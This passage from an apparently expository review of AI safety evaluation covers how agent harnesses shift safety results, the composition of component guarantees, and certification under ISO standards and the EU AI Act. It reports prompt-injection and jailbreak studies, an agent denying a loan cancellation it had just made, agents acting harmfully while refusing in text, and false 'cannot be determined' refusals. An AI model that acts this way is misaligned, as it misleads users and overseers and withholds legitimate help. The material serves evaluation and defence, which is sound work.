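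The format of a question can affect the score even without a harness. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models 220 matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended form raised the score by 19.6 points on sycophancy, 5.7 on truthfulness and 4.8 on bias, but lowered it by 9.2 on a test of general knowledge. GPT-5.2 did best on sycophancy in the multiple-choice form, and Opus 4.6 did best in the open-ended form. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so part of each difference may come from the scoring.

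Open-ended questions raised the bias and truthfulness scores, while map-reduce lowered them. The conversion halfway through map-reduce probably caused the drop, because an answer to an open question may not fit any of the options that the last step has to choose from.

Gringras did not restore the options on the sycophancy questions, so their loss may not explain why Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions. Another possible cause is the user's opinions. Each sycophancy question describes the person asking, and some of the smaller questions repeated that person's politics or values. This happened in 50% of cases with Opus and 26% with Llama 4. Opus resisted sycophancy in 19% of the cases with these details and 46% of the cases without them. The second figure is close to its 49% without a harness. But the two groups contain different questions, so the details may not have caused the difference.

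The instructions inside a harness can matter more than its structure. Gringras ran six models through chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions about what to check. Scores on the bias benchmark moved by less than 4 points with minimal instructions, but fell by 2 to 22 points with aggressive instructions to look for bias. In many of the additional errors, the model answered "cannot be determined" when the passage contained the answer, which resembles a false refusal. The minimal chain works like the inert substitute from the section on calculating contributions, because it keeps the extra calls but removes most of their function.

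### Larger effects under attack

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, found much larger differences. They put four GPT models into five harnesses for chemistry and biology research and sent each combination 50 harmful chemistry requests. With the requests as written, GPT-5.2 on its own gave a harmful answer to 2% of them in at least one of three attempts, compared with 72% inside a harness called DrugAgent. Under an adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 2% of requests on its own and to between 38% and 60% in the five harnesses.

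The adaptive attack's 2% success rate against GPT-5.5 without a harness probably understates what an attacker could achieve, because simply rewording the requests succeeded 26% of the time within three attempts. An attacker who tried both methods would succeed at least 26% of the time. The rise to 60% with a harness is still large, but it is closer to 34 points than to 58. Lee and colleagues also ran each adaptive attack only once.

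Removing tools or memory from the harness did not reveal what weakens the model's refusals. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded 54% of the time against the STELLA harness, 52% without its external tools and 56% without its memory. Against another harness, Biomni, it succeeded 56% of the time with tools and 60% without. Other possible causes include the harness's instructions and its repeated calls to the model. These leave-one-out tests could also have missed the effect of one part if another part weakened the refusals enough on its own. Giving the bare model only the harness's instructions would be a useful next test.

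*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 128 simulated tasks, each combining an ordinary request with a malicious instruction in something the agent has to read, such as a configuration file or an email. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did what the attacker wanted in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw harness, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. It completed the user's task at least 92% of the time in all three, so Hermes and Nanobot did not lower the attack rate by preventing the agent from working.

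*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) controlled for ability more strictly. It paired each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless version and counted a risky task only if the agent had completed the harmless one in all four attempts. GLM-5.3 caused harm at least once in four attempts on 28.4% of the eligible tasks in the simple Mini-SWE-agent harness and on 77.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. It passed 96.2% of the harmless tasks in both harnesses, though not necessarily the same ones.

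Codex instructs the model to keep working until it has solved the problem, and Feng and colleagues suggest that such instructions can make a model continue when it would otherwise stop. In one run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered pausing, but went ahead because the harness had instructed it to work autonomously. In another run of the same task, it interpreted the same instruction differently and stopped. Their explanation cannot apply equally to all models, because Kimi-K3's overall rate was only 4 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent, and one Qwen model's rate was 5 points lower.

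The effects were smaller in a simulated bank without attackers. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested four open-weight models in five harnesses, with 156 cases per combination (3,120 conversations). The agent had to follow rules on, for example, refunds, loan withdrawals and suspicious transfers. A case counted as correct if the agent broke no rule and took every required action. The average score across models ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%, depending on the harness. One model's score ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%, while another's varied by only 1.9 points.

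The best harness in that study added a reviewer, a second copy of the same model that approved or blocked each action. It cut the share of conversations with a violation from 9.6% to 6.4% without increasing the share in which the agent failed to do something it should have done. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit on withdrawing from a loan, probably because it made the same mistakes with dates as the agent. In the worst harness, the agent had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its input. Violations occurred in 17.1% of conversations when the search missed the relevant rule and in 10.3% when it found it. Retrieval can therefore reduce safety when it misses rules, as well as when it succeeds in finding dangerous information.

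### Why the results differ

The table compares the spread of results across harnesses, which include the bare model for both Gringras and Lee et al. The figures for Lee et al. come from the adaptive attack, and those for Feng et al. cover the seven models that ran in all five harnesses.

| Study | What the test measured | Attacker | Gap between harness averages | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
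| Gringras | Mostly multiple-choice answers | No | 7 points | 16 points |
| Huyut | Actions and messages | No | 5 points | 12 points |
| Lee and colleagues | Written answers | Yes | 35 points | 58 points |
| Bai and colleagues | Actions | Yes | 22 points | 42 points |
| Feng and colleagues | Actions | Yes | 8 points | 49 points |

Pooling results across models explains part of the disagreement. In every study, the harness changed at least one model's results by much more than it changed the average. This is clearest in the programming benchmark, where the average rate of harm across all seven models is 7 points higher in Codex than in Mini-SWE-agent. Excluding GLM-5.3 reduces the difference to 0.3 points, so nearly all of what looks like a general weakness of Codex comes from one model.

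How large the harness effect looks also depends on the statistic. The harness averages in Bai and colleagues' study differ by 22 points, but by the calculation that gave about 0.5% for Gringras, the choice of harness would explain only about 3% of the variance in individual outcomes. An effect can therefore explain little of the variance and still be large enough to matter to developers.

The size of a harness's effect fits the presence of an attacker better than it fits whether a study graded actions or text. STELLA, for example, stayed within 2 points of every bare model when Lee and colleagues sent the requests as written, but raised the success of the adaptive attack on GPT-5.5 by 52 points. The studies only partly support the idea that a harness affects actions more than text because it controls what an agent can do. Lee and colleagues graded written answers and found the largest differences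 of all, while Huyut graded mostly actions and found small ones. Five studies that differ in many other ways cannot settle which factor matters more, but they are a good reason not to infer resistance to attack from a harness's results on ordinary questions.

Some tests also barely use the harness. In Gringras's study, the ReAct harness called the model again only after the model had used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the recorded runs. The rest were single calls with extra instructions, so it is unsurprising that ReAct's results were close to those of a direct call.

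### When safe text accompanies an unsafe action

A model can refuse a request in writing while still acting on it, so a tester who reads only the reply would record a refusal. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, 33.6% of the searches on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. The tool could only read web pages, so these searches did no damage. The same mismatch would be far more serious with a tool that sends money or deletes files.

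Huyut found a similar problem in what the agent said after it acted. In 26% of the conversations with a violation, the agent denied the action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a customer's loan after the deadline and then told the customer it was too late to cancel. The customer's next message was scripted as if the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the denial.

The harness also seems to have contributed. The share rose to 41% in a harness where the model wrote its list of actions before its message. In several of these conversations, the model corrected its date calculation in the message, after it had already listed the wrong action. Asking for the calculation first might prevent some of these errors.

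Recognising a risk does not guarantee a safe action either. Bai and colleagues report that GLM-5.2 identified a specific danger in 92% of its OpenClaw runs but still did what the attacker wanted in 55%, so it did both in at least 47%. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares judgement with behaviour more directly. Given a description of a proposed action, GLM-5.2 correctly decided whether to allow it, block it or wait in 97.7% of cases. When it had to gather the evidence and take a single action itself in the same harness, it succeeded in only 32.1%. The tasks differed and the second kind had more ways to fail, so the gap does not measure unsafe behaviour alone.

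Safety training on text alone can still make a model's actions safer. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models on written refusals of 80 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary answers but without any tool calls. In three models, searches on new harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 points, while they still searched for at least 95% of harmless ones. The other four lost too much of their ability to use the search tool for a fair comparison. Testers should therefore measure text and actions separately and take the actions from the system's log.

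### Crossing models with harnesses

A developer who plans to change the model, the harness or both needs a *crossed design*, which tests every model in every harness. Bai and colleagues did this with four models and three harnesses. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% | 52.2% |
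| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% | 67.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% | 24.3% |
| Average | 55.2% | 33.0% | 42.4% | 43.5% |

If models and harnesses contributed separately, each rate would equal the model's average plus the harness's average minus the overall average. The prediction for GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw would then be about 42%, nearly 13 points below the actual rate. MiniMax M3 in Nanobot is also 13 points worse than predicted, while all three of Kimi K2.6's rates are within 2 points of their predictions. The models account for about two thirds of the variation among the twelve rates, the harnesses for just under a fifth, and the interaction between them for the remaining 16%.

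With two models and two harnesses, the interaction is how much more a change of harness affects one model's rate than the other's. Moving from Nanobot to OpenClaw raises MiniMax M3's rate by 4.4 points and GLM-5.2's by 42.1, so the interaction is 37.7 points. A developer who had tested every combination except GLM in OpenClaw would have predicted a rate of 17% for it, but the actual rate is 55%. The better choice of model also depends on the harness, because GLM is safer in Nanobot and MiniMax is safer in OpenClaw.

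A large interaction does not always affect the choice of model. The same move raises Kimi K2.6's rate by 25.7 points, which gives an interaction of 21 points with MiniMax. But MiniMax is safer than Kimi in all three harnesses, so a developer choosing between them would pick MiniMax whichever harness they used.

The size of the interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or proportions. Moving from OpenClaw to Hermes lowers GLM's rate by 30.9 points and MiniMax's by 16.4, an interaction of 14.5 points. Proportionally, the reductions are 56% for GLM and 53% for MiniMax, so there is almost no interaction. Points are better for estimating how many attacks will succeed, while proportions may be more useful for predicting how the change of harness would affect a third model. The tester should choose a scale before seeing the results.

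Interactions are hard to measure precisely, because each estimate combines the errors of four rates. Detecting an interaction takes twice as many attempts per configuration as detecting a simple difference of the same size, and detecting one half that size takes eight times as many. In Huyut's study, the overall test for an interaction gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This is weak evidence of an interaction, but it does not show that there is none. With 156 cases per configuration and about 90% correct, an interaction between two models and two harnesses has a margin of error of roughly 9 percentage points either way, or somewhat less because every configuration faced the same cases.

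To show that a result transfers, the tester should set a margin in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the interaction lies inside it. Gringras used this approach for the average effects of ReAct and the critic, with a margin of 2 points. If the interval extends beyond the margin, the developer should test the exact combination that will ship instead of predicting its rate from the rates of other combinations.

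Besides taking the usual precautions for comparing configurations, the tester should save the full input to every model call. This would reveal whether any answer options or safety instructions failed to reach the model. The tester can also run harmless versions of the tasks to check whether a combination that seems safe is just unable to do the work. Testing the bare model, and an inert harness that makes the same calls with neutral instructions, helps to locate the cause of any difference.

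Some combinations may be impossible to test fairly. Feng and colleagues did not run GPT models in Claude Code or Claude models in Codex, because each harness discards the other company's hidden reasoning between steps. A tester should leave the results for such combinations blank, since estimating them from the averages would assume that the model and harness don't interact.

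## When claims about components add up to a claim about the system

Developers cannot always test the exact system that will ship, because there can be too many combinations of components. Five models, four retrievers and six classifiers can be combined in 120 ways, and every update adds more. Developers and regulators would rather test each component once and infer the properties of the combined system (the next section covers what regulators can do with component tests). This inference is called *composition*, and it is valid only under certain conditions.

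### Assumptions and guarantees

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a standard engineering method for deriving claims about a system from claims about its components. Each component has a contract with two parts. The *assumption* is a condition on what the component receives, and the *guarantee* is what the component does as long as that condition holds. If the assumption is false, the component can do anything without breaking its contract. The contracts support a claim about the system only if the guarantees together imply it and each assumption follows from another component's guarantee or from a fact about the outside world that someone has checked.

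*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies this method to AI agents. In its example, an agent guarantees that it will issue refunds only within an authorised limit, and assumes that a separate policy service supplies valid information about that limit. If the service reports a limit of €5,000 when the real one is €50, and the agent refunds €3,000, the agent has kept its contract and the fault lies with the service. The paper's monitor records failed assumptions separately from broken guarantees, so it would log this case as a failed assumption.

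A contract can also be true but worthless, because every component satisfies a contract whose assumption never holds. Xiao and colleagues check that an assumption is possible, but an assumption that holds in one conversation out of a thousand would still pass. A tester should therefore measure how often each assumption holds in real traffic.

### A retriever, a model and an output classifier

Suppose that the invented online shop wants to claim that its assistant never gives a customer someone else's address or phone number. It writes these contracts:

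| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | The harness supplies the signed-in customer's account number. | Every document comes from that customer's file or the shop's public pages. |
| Model | The documents contain nobody else's personal data. | Any personal data in the reply comes from the documents or the customer's own messages. |
| Output classifier | The reply is in English. | The classifier blocks any reply with an address or phone number that is not the customer's own. |

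The shop seems to have two safeguards. The retriever and the model together should keep other people's data out of the reply, and the classifier should catch any that still gets into it.

Now suppose a courier left a parcel with a neighbour, and an employee wrote the neighbour's address in the customer's file. The customer asks in Polish where the parcel is. The retriever returns the note, which comes from the customer's file, and the model repeats the address, which comes from the documents. The classifier lets the reply through because it is in Polish, and the shop designed and tested the classifier only for English. The system has given the customer the neighbour's address even though every component satisfied its contract.

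The chain breaks because a document from the customer's file can still contain someone else's data, so the retriever's guarantee is too weak to support the model's assumption. The classifier assumes that replies are in English, but no component guarantees this. The shop could have found both gaps by comparing the rows of the table, without running any tests.

To close the gaps, the shop could remove other people's details from staff notes and test the classifier in every language the model uses. It would then have to compare the contracts again, because each repair changes one of them.

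Information can also change as it passes from one component to the next. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment to a merchant whom the system knows by a short name. A policy check approves the payment, and a later component translates the name into a bank account number. An attacker who controls that component can substitute their own account number. The component's digital signature is still genuine and the payment tool is still on the allowed list, but nothing checks that the account belongs to the approved merchant. Zheng and Yang therefore add two entries to each contract: the fields that a component must leave unchanged, and the changes it may make to other fields if independent evidence supports them.

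In 2,560 simulated attacks, Zheng and Yang's full system allowed no harmful actions, while the best incomplete version allowed them in 65.6% of attacks. Zheng and Yang run a security company and designed both the system and the faults in the test. They state that the results do not estimate the success rate of real attacks.

### Adding up failure rates

A real component's guarantee sometimes fails. Suppose the shop has closed the gaps, and in tests with attackers the retriever's guarantee fails in 0.5% of conversations and the model's in 2%. Someone else's data can reach the classifier only if at least one of these guarantees fails, so the data reaches it in at most 0.5% + 2% = 2.5% of conversations.

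This *union bound* holds whether or not the failures are related. If they were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 = 2.49%, barely lower than the bound. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, likewise adds the error rates from adapting a model and from grounding its answers in documents, and multiplies the success rates only when it explicitly assumes independence.

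Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply the same reasoning to three layers of checks around an agent such as a care robot. One layer compares the robot's plan with the user's wishes and the rules, another checks that the surroundings are suitable, and the last controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption. If the guarantees hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, all three hold together with a probability of at least

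*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If three layers each work 99% of the time, then all three work at once at least 97% of the time. This bound falls as the system grows, to 80% for twenty such components.

The exact probability is

P(first holds) × P(second holds, given the first) × P(third holds, given the first two).

To use this formula, the shop would have to test the model on documents from the real retriever, because the model might fail at a different rate on tidy documents written for the test. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these conditional rates are hard to estimate. The steps of an agent's work influence one another, so standard statistical methods do not apply directly, and each new model requires new estimates.

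The shop cannot treat the output classifier in the same way, because the classifier matters only after the retriever or the model has failed. If it missed 5% of disclosures in a separate test, multiplying would give a final rate of 2.5% × 5% = 0.125%. That is correct only if the classifier misses the same share of the disclosures that the retriever and model actually produce. Without evidence of this, the component results support only a rate of 2.5%, twenty times higher. Separate tests also overestimated the protection from Alotaibi and Ahmed's six weak safeguards.

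*ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, proves that contracts for two components can support a contract for the whole system. If the two verifications are independent, the confidence in the system contract is the product of their confidence levels. Two claims at 95% confidence therefore support a joint claim at about 90%, so a developer who wants 95% for the system needs about 97.5% for each component.

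### Two harmless capabilities

A combination can be dangerous even if no component fails. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) represents each agent as a set of capabilities. Rules specify which capabilities make others possible. The *closure* of a set, written cl, is everything the agent can reach by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

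The smallest example has three capabilities. Let *u*₁ be reading confidential files, *u*₂ sending email outside the company, and *f* the forbidden capability of sending confidential files outside. The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together make *f* possible. One agent has *u*₁ and the other has *u*₂:

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, which is safe.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe.

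By the theorem, two safe sets can combine into an unsafe one. This can happen only when a rule has at least two conditions. If every rule had just one, two agents together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone, so checking each agent separately would be enough.

Spera looked for such joint dependencies in 900 multi-tool task trajectories from two public benchmarks and found at least one in 42.6% of them (95% confidence interval 39.4–45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. Joint dependencies are usually harmless. In Spera's example, an agent needs both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The 42.6% figure therefore measures how common the theorem's precondition is, not how often a combination is dangerous. Spera acknowledges that the automatic method for finding dependencies may overcount or undercount them. Spera had also not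 yet completed a planned replication on two more benchmarks.

Spera concedes the mathematics is not new. Researchers in logic programming already knew that combining facts can produce new consequences, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to AI agents and propose ways of auditing them.

The theorem shows that a team of agents isn't necessarily safe just because each member passed a test alone, but developers can still test the team as a whole. If the rules are known, a computer can quickly calculate the closure of the combined capabilities and check it for forbidden ones. Spera also proves that a team is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include one of the smallest unsafe sets, so a developer could list those sets in advance. Writing a complete list of rules for a real product is harder,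 and a missing rule can make a dangerous team look safe.

Spera goes too far in claiming that better component design cannot fix the problem. The agent that reads files could guarantee that it never passes their contents to anything that can send email. Spera's model cannot express that guarantee, because it makes every capability available to the whole team. It cannot represent a guard classifier either, because in the model, removing a component never makes a safe system unsafe, whereas removing a classifier from a real product can.

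The three-capability example also contradicts another of the paper's theorems, that added capabilities bring diminishing returns. Adding *u*₂ gives one new capability to an agent that has none, but two to an agent that already has *u*₁. The main theorem does not depend on the diminishing-returns theorem.

A similar problem can occur inside a model. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) found that adapters that seem harmless individually can weaken a model's safety when merged. Even a harmless merge depends on each adapter fitting the base model. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) examined 80 randomly chosen public adapters and found that only 7.5% passed an audit for the base model named in their description. That paper measured lost ability, not safety, but a safety test of an adapter also means little if the adapter is used with the wrong model. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that merging makes it harder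 to trace a model's behaviour to a particular adapter's provider.

### Privacy losses add up, but secrecy can fail

Some properties do compose. *Differential privacy* limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. A release has a privacy loss of at most ε if including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most *e*^ε. When someone publishes two statistics about the same people, with losses ε₁ and ε₂, the factors multiply:

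*e*^ε₁ × *e*^ε₂ = *e*^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The losses therefore add up. Ten releases with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, a factor of about 2.7. The bound holds even if an analyst chooses each question after seeing the previous answers, as long as every release uses fresh noise. But fifty such releases could reach a loss of 5, a factor of about 148, which offers little protection.

Secrecy can fail when two secure parts are connected. Suppose a machine receives secret messages and sends out a random number of messages of its own, as likely to be odd as even. It then publicly announces whether the total number received and sent is odd or even. Because the number sent is random, the announcement reveals nothing about the secret messages.

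Two of these machines can be connected so that each sends its secret messages to the other, and secrets from outside enter only the first. Both machines count every message that passes between them, but only the first counts the messages from outside. If one machine reports "odd" and the other "even", the number of outside messages must be odd. An observer then learns something about the secrets that neither machine would have revealed alone. Computer scientists have known of such failures since the 1980s, when Daryl McCullough proposed a stricter secrecy property that still holds when machines are connected.

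Differential privacy composes because its bound holds whatever else an observer knows, so one release cannot undermine another's guarantee. The machine's secrecy depends on the unstated assumption that nobody else reveals anything about its random messages. An attack success rate likewise depends on the rest of the configuration.

### Guarantees in code outside the model

A developer can avoid relying on the model's behaviour by having ordinary code check its actions. Two papers from October 2026 take this approach.

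*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts a company's written policy into rules that code applies before each tool call. A language model proposes the rules once, and a program then repairs or rejects defective ones. While the agent runs, the code relies only on the user's messages and tool results, so the agent cannot get around a rule by claiming that the user has approved something.

The share of the agent's changes to records that violated the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in a simulated airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in a simulated shop. The airline agent also made only a third as many changes, but the share of its runs that completed the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%. The same airline rules reduced the share of changes that violated the policy from 86.9% to 7.1% for a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, though that model made only 28 changes with the rules in place.

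NOMOS governs an agent's tool calls but not what it writes, so it would not stop the shop's assistant from revealing the neighbour's address. If the compiler misses part of the policy, NOMOS does not enforce that part and gives no warning. In the simulated shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses that had no rule. In a simulated bank, the rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. They blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 tests the agent instead sent an existing payee the money the attacker had requested. An attacker who could add a transaction to the history might become an approved payee.

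Protection can also stop an agent from completing harmless tasks. In a simulated messaging workspace, attack success fell from 70.5% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Many of these tasks required the agent to use links or contact people it had found in messages, which the attacks also tried to make it do. Yu and colleagues have not released the code, so outsiders cannot fully check how the protection works.

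The rules can also interfere with one another. The language model turned an instruction to authenticate users first into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication. The program caught this mistake because it checks whether a rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it. But it checks each rule separately, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other, leaving the agent stuck.

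In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) require the agent to supply, with each tool call, a mathematical proof that the call will respect the agreed conditions whatever the tool returns. A small program checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. In their example, a travel agency's agent can spend at most €2,000, send the customer's passport only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. Ciliberto and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that such conditions hold throughout the contract even if the agent is malicious.

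Their guarantee relies on assumptions about things outside the agent. The agent must have no other way to affect what the contract protects, and the tool descriptions must cover everything the tools can do. The system's records must also match reality. If a hotel cancels a booking it had confirmed, a record that it confirmed the booking stays true, but a record that the room is still reserved becomes false. Finally, the contract's conditions must express what the parties want. A contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates could produce a useless trip.

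The paper leaves practical questions open, including whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether people can write contracts that capture their intentions. Checking tool calls also does not keep information from the company that hosts the agent's model, which receives everything the agent sends to the model.

Ciliberto and colleagues also explain when developers can reuse proofs about separate modules. Suppose one module handles payments and another handles bookings. Their guarantees still hold when the modules are combined if running one changes the other only in ways that the other's proof already allows. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while a booking is in progress, so the payment module's proof has to allow for charges that arrive when the module is idle. If it does not, the developer must revise the proof or analyse the two modules together.

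A claim about the whole system may still need its own argument. If two payment services share a budget of €2,000 and each guarantees to spend no more than €2,000, they could together spend €4,000 without either breaking its guarantee. The contract must therefore also limit their combined spending.

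## Using component evidence in certification

A certificate is an assessor's statement that a named thing met a stated standard on a certain date. The conclusions a buyer can draw depend first on what was certified. For the invented shop, an assessor could certify the hosted model, the output classifier, the finished assistant or the shop's working practices.

| Certified object | What an assessor can establish | What stays open |
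|---|---|---|
| A model | How often these weights respond harmfully with a given prompt and settings | The effect of a product's own prompts, filters, documents and tools |
| A safeguard | How much harmful material it catches in a fixed test, and how many false refusals it causes | Whether it receives such material in the product, and whether the model would have refused anyway |
| A configuration | The attack success rate of one exact product | The safety of every later version |
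| An organisation's process | Whether the company tests, records and reviews its work properly | Whether any particular product is safe |

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, applies to organisations. A process certificate stays valid when products are updated, so it is cheap to maintain. However, a well-run company can still release an assistant that leaks addresses.

A certificate covers what customers use only if it is issued for a configuration. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about alignment benchmarks, most of which score a model's answers to fixed inputs. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report whether their safeguards are adequate for each major deployment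 configuration.

The assessor then needs proof that the system in use is still the one that passed. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed public documentation from seven model developers and six hosting companies. None of the 13 published enough for an outsider to trace a safety evaluation to the system in use, though a certifier might get more information under a contract.

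### Parts certified before the vehicle exists

Carmakers buy chips and control software that suppliers developed before anyone had designed the car. ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a part a *safety element out of context* and sets out a procedure for it:

1. The supplier assumes how a vehicle will use the part, which dangerous failures the part must prevent and how strict that requirement is, on a scale from A to D.
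2. The supplier designs and tests the part against these assumptions and records them.
3. The carmaker checks each assumption against the real vehicle.
4. If an assumption does not hold, the carmaker or supplier changes the design or shows that the mismatch is harmless.

Suppose the supplier of a motor controller assumes that another unit will cut the power within 50 milliseconds of a warning signal. In a car where this takes 100 milliseconds, the controller works the same way, but the carmaker cannot rely on the supplier's evidence. This is assume-guarantee reasoning with a named company responsible for checking each assumption.

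The supplier of a guard classifier could hand over a similar list:

| Recorded assumption | How the integrator can check it |
|---|---|
| Requests are in English. | Count the languages in the product's logs. |
| The classifier receives the whole conversation. | Read the inputs that the harness saved. |
| The harness blocks whatever the classifier flags. | Send a planted harmful request and follow it through the system. |
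| The protected model is a particular version (essential for a probe). | Ask the model's provider, who may not answer. |
| Attackers use methods like those in the supplier's tests. | Attack the finished product, since no inspection will settle it. |

Much of the car industry's practice transfers well, because an integrator can easily check languages, inputs and blocking. The assumption about attackers is harder to check. Car parts mostly fail from wear or design faults, whereas an attacker searches for requests that the supplier did not foresee. ISO 26262 leaves deliberate attacks to a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

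Suppliers also can't describe a classifier's inputs as precisely as they can specify a voltage range. Most of Karne's monitors caught far fewer harmful requests when the wording was indirect than when it was blunt, so an integrator would learn almost nothing from the description "tested on harmful requests".

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) distinguishes establishing a guarantee under stated assumptions from justifying reliance on it in an application. In the car procedure, the supplier establishes the guarantee and the carmaker justifies relying on it. An AI integrator can do what the carmaker does only with enough access to check the assumptions.

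### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that provide AI systems, which they may build on someone else's model.

A model provider must give companies that integrate the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The Act's list includes the tasks the model is suitable for, its acceptable-use policy, its input and output formats and the technical means of integrating it. It omits refusal rates and the provider's filter settings, which the shop would need for its inventory of components. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses *systemic risk*, meaning harm that could spread on a large scale.

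Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out that the law names broad risks but not the technical tests that would provide meaningful evidence about them.

The provider of a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, must show that the whole system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Article 25 requires that provider and its suppliers of components, tools and services to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Suppliers are exempt if they publish their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This rule therefore doesn't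 require the maker of a free and open-source guard classifier to help the integrator. The shop's assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop would have to rely on the model provider's general information and whatever its contracts add.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has had power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponed rules include Article 25's rule for suppliers.

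### What public grades measure

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak-resistance grade from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The researchers sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, both as written and after applying known jailbreak techniques. The jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. This increase of 7.6 percentage points is the *resilience gap*.

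The three smallest models averaged a gap of about 21 points, so the other five averaged about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. They may have failed to understand the altered requests, or refused anything that resembled a jailbreak, regardless of its content. The grader may also have misclassified the responses.

MLCommons grades a model by dividing its rate of unsafe responses by that of a fixed reference model. If the reference rate were 10%, a model at 5% or below would earn "Very Good", one at 14% "Good", one at 20% "Fair" and one at 30% "Poor". "Excellent" requires an absolute rate of at most 0.1%. The 264 unaltered requests are too few to establish that, since a model with a true rate of about 1.1% could still produce no unsafe responses.

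The grader's measured error rates also do not fit the benchmark results. On 859 human-labelled responses, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A grader with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses even if every one were safe, yet it flagged only 18.7% under attack. The labelled responses must differ from the benchmark's, which makes these error rates unsuitable for correcting the published results. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise. They consider the relative grades usable because errors common to all models partly cancel, but acknowledge that errors may differ between models.

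The grade does not identify which component is responsible, because the test uses only prompts and responses, without access to system prompts or classifiers. Maple and colleagues note that the same test can run on a bare model or on a product with guardrails. Running it on both would give the guardrails' joint leave-one-out effect. Version 1.0 did not do this. It tested models on a single hosting service, Together AI, and two of the ten chosen models dropped out when the service changed its offerings.

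FAR.AI, a research organisation, runs a leaderboard with a narrower scope. According to Maple and colleagues, it covers offensive cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but not everyday hazards such as hate or self-harm. Emmerson and colleagues say it emphasises how well safeguards resist attackers. The leaderboard comes closer to rating safeguards than MLCommons's grade does, but a single score for a provider's safeguards cannot separate the effect of trained refusals from that of filters.

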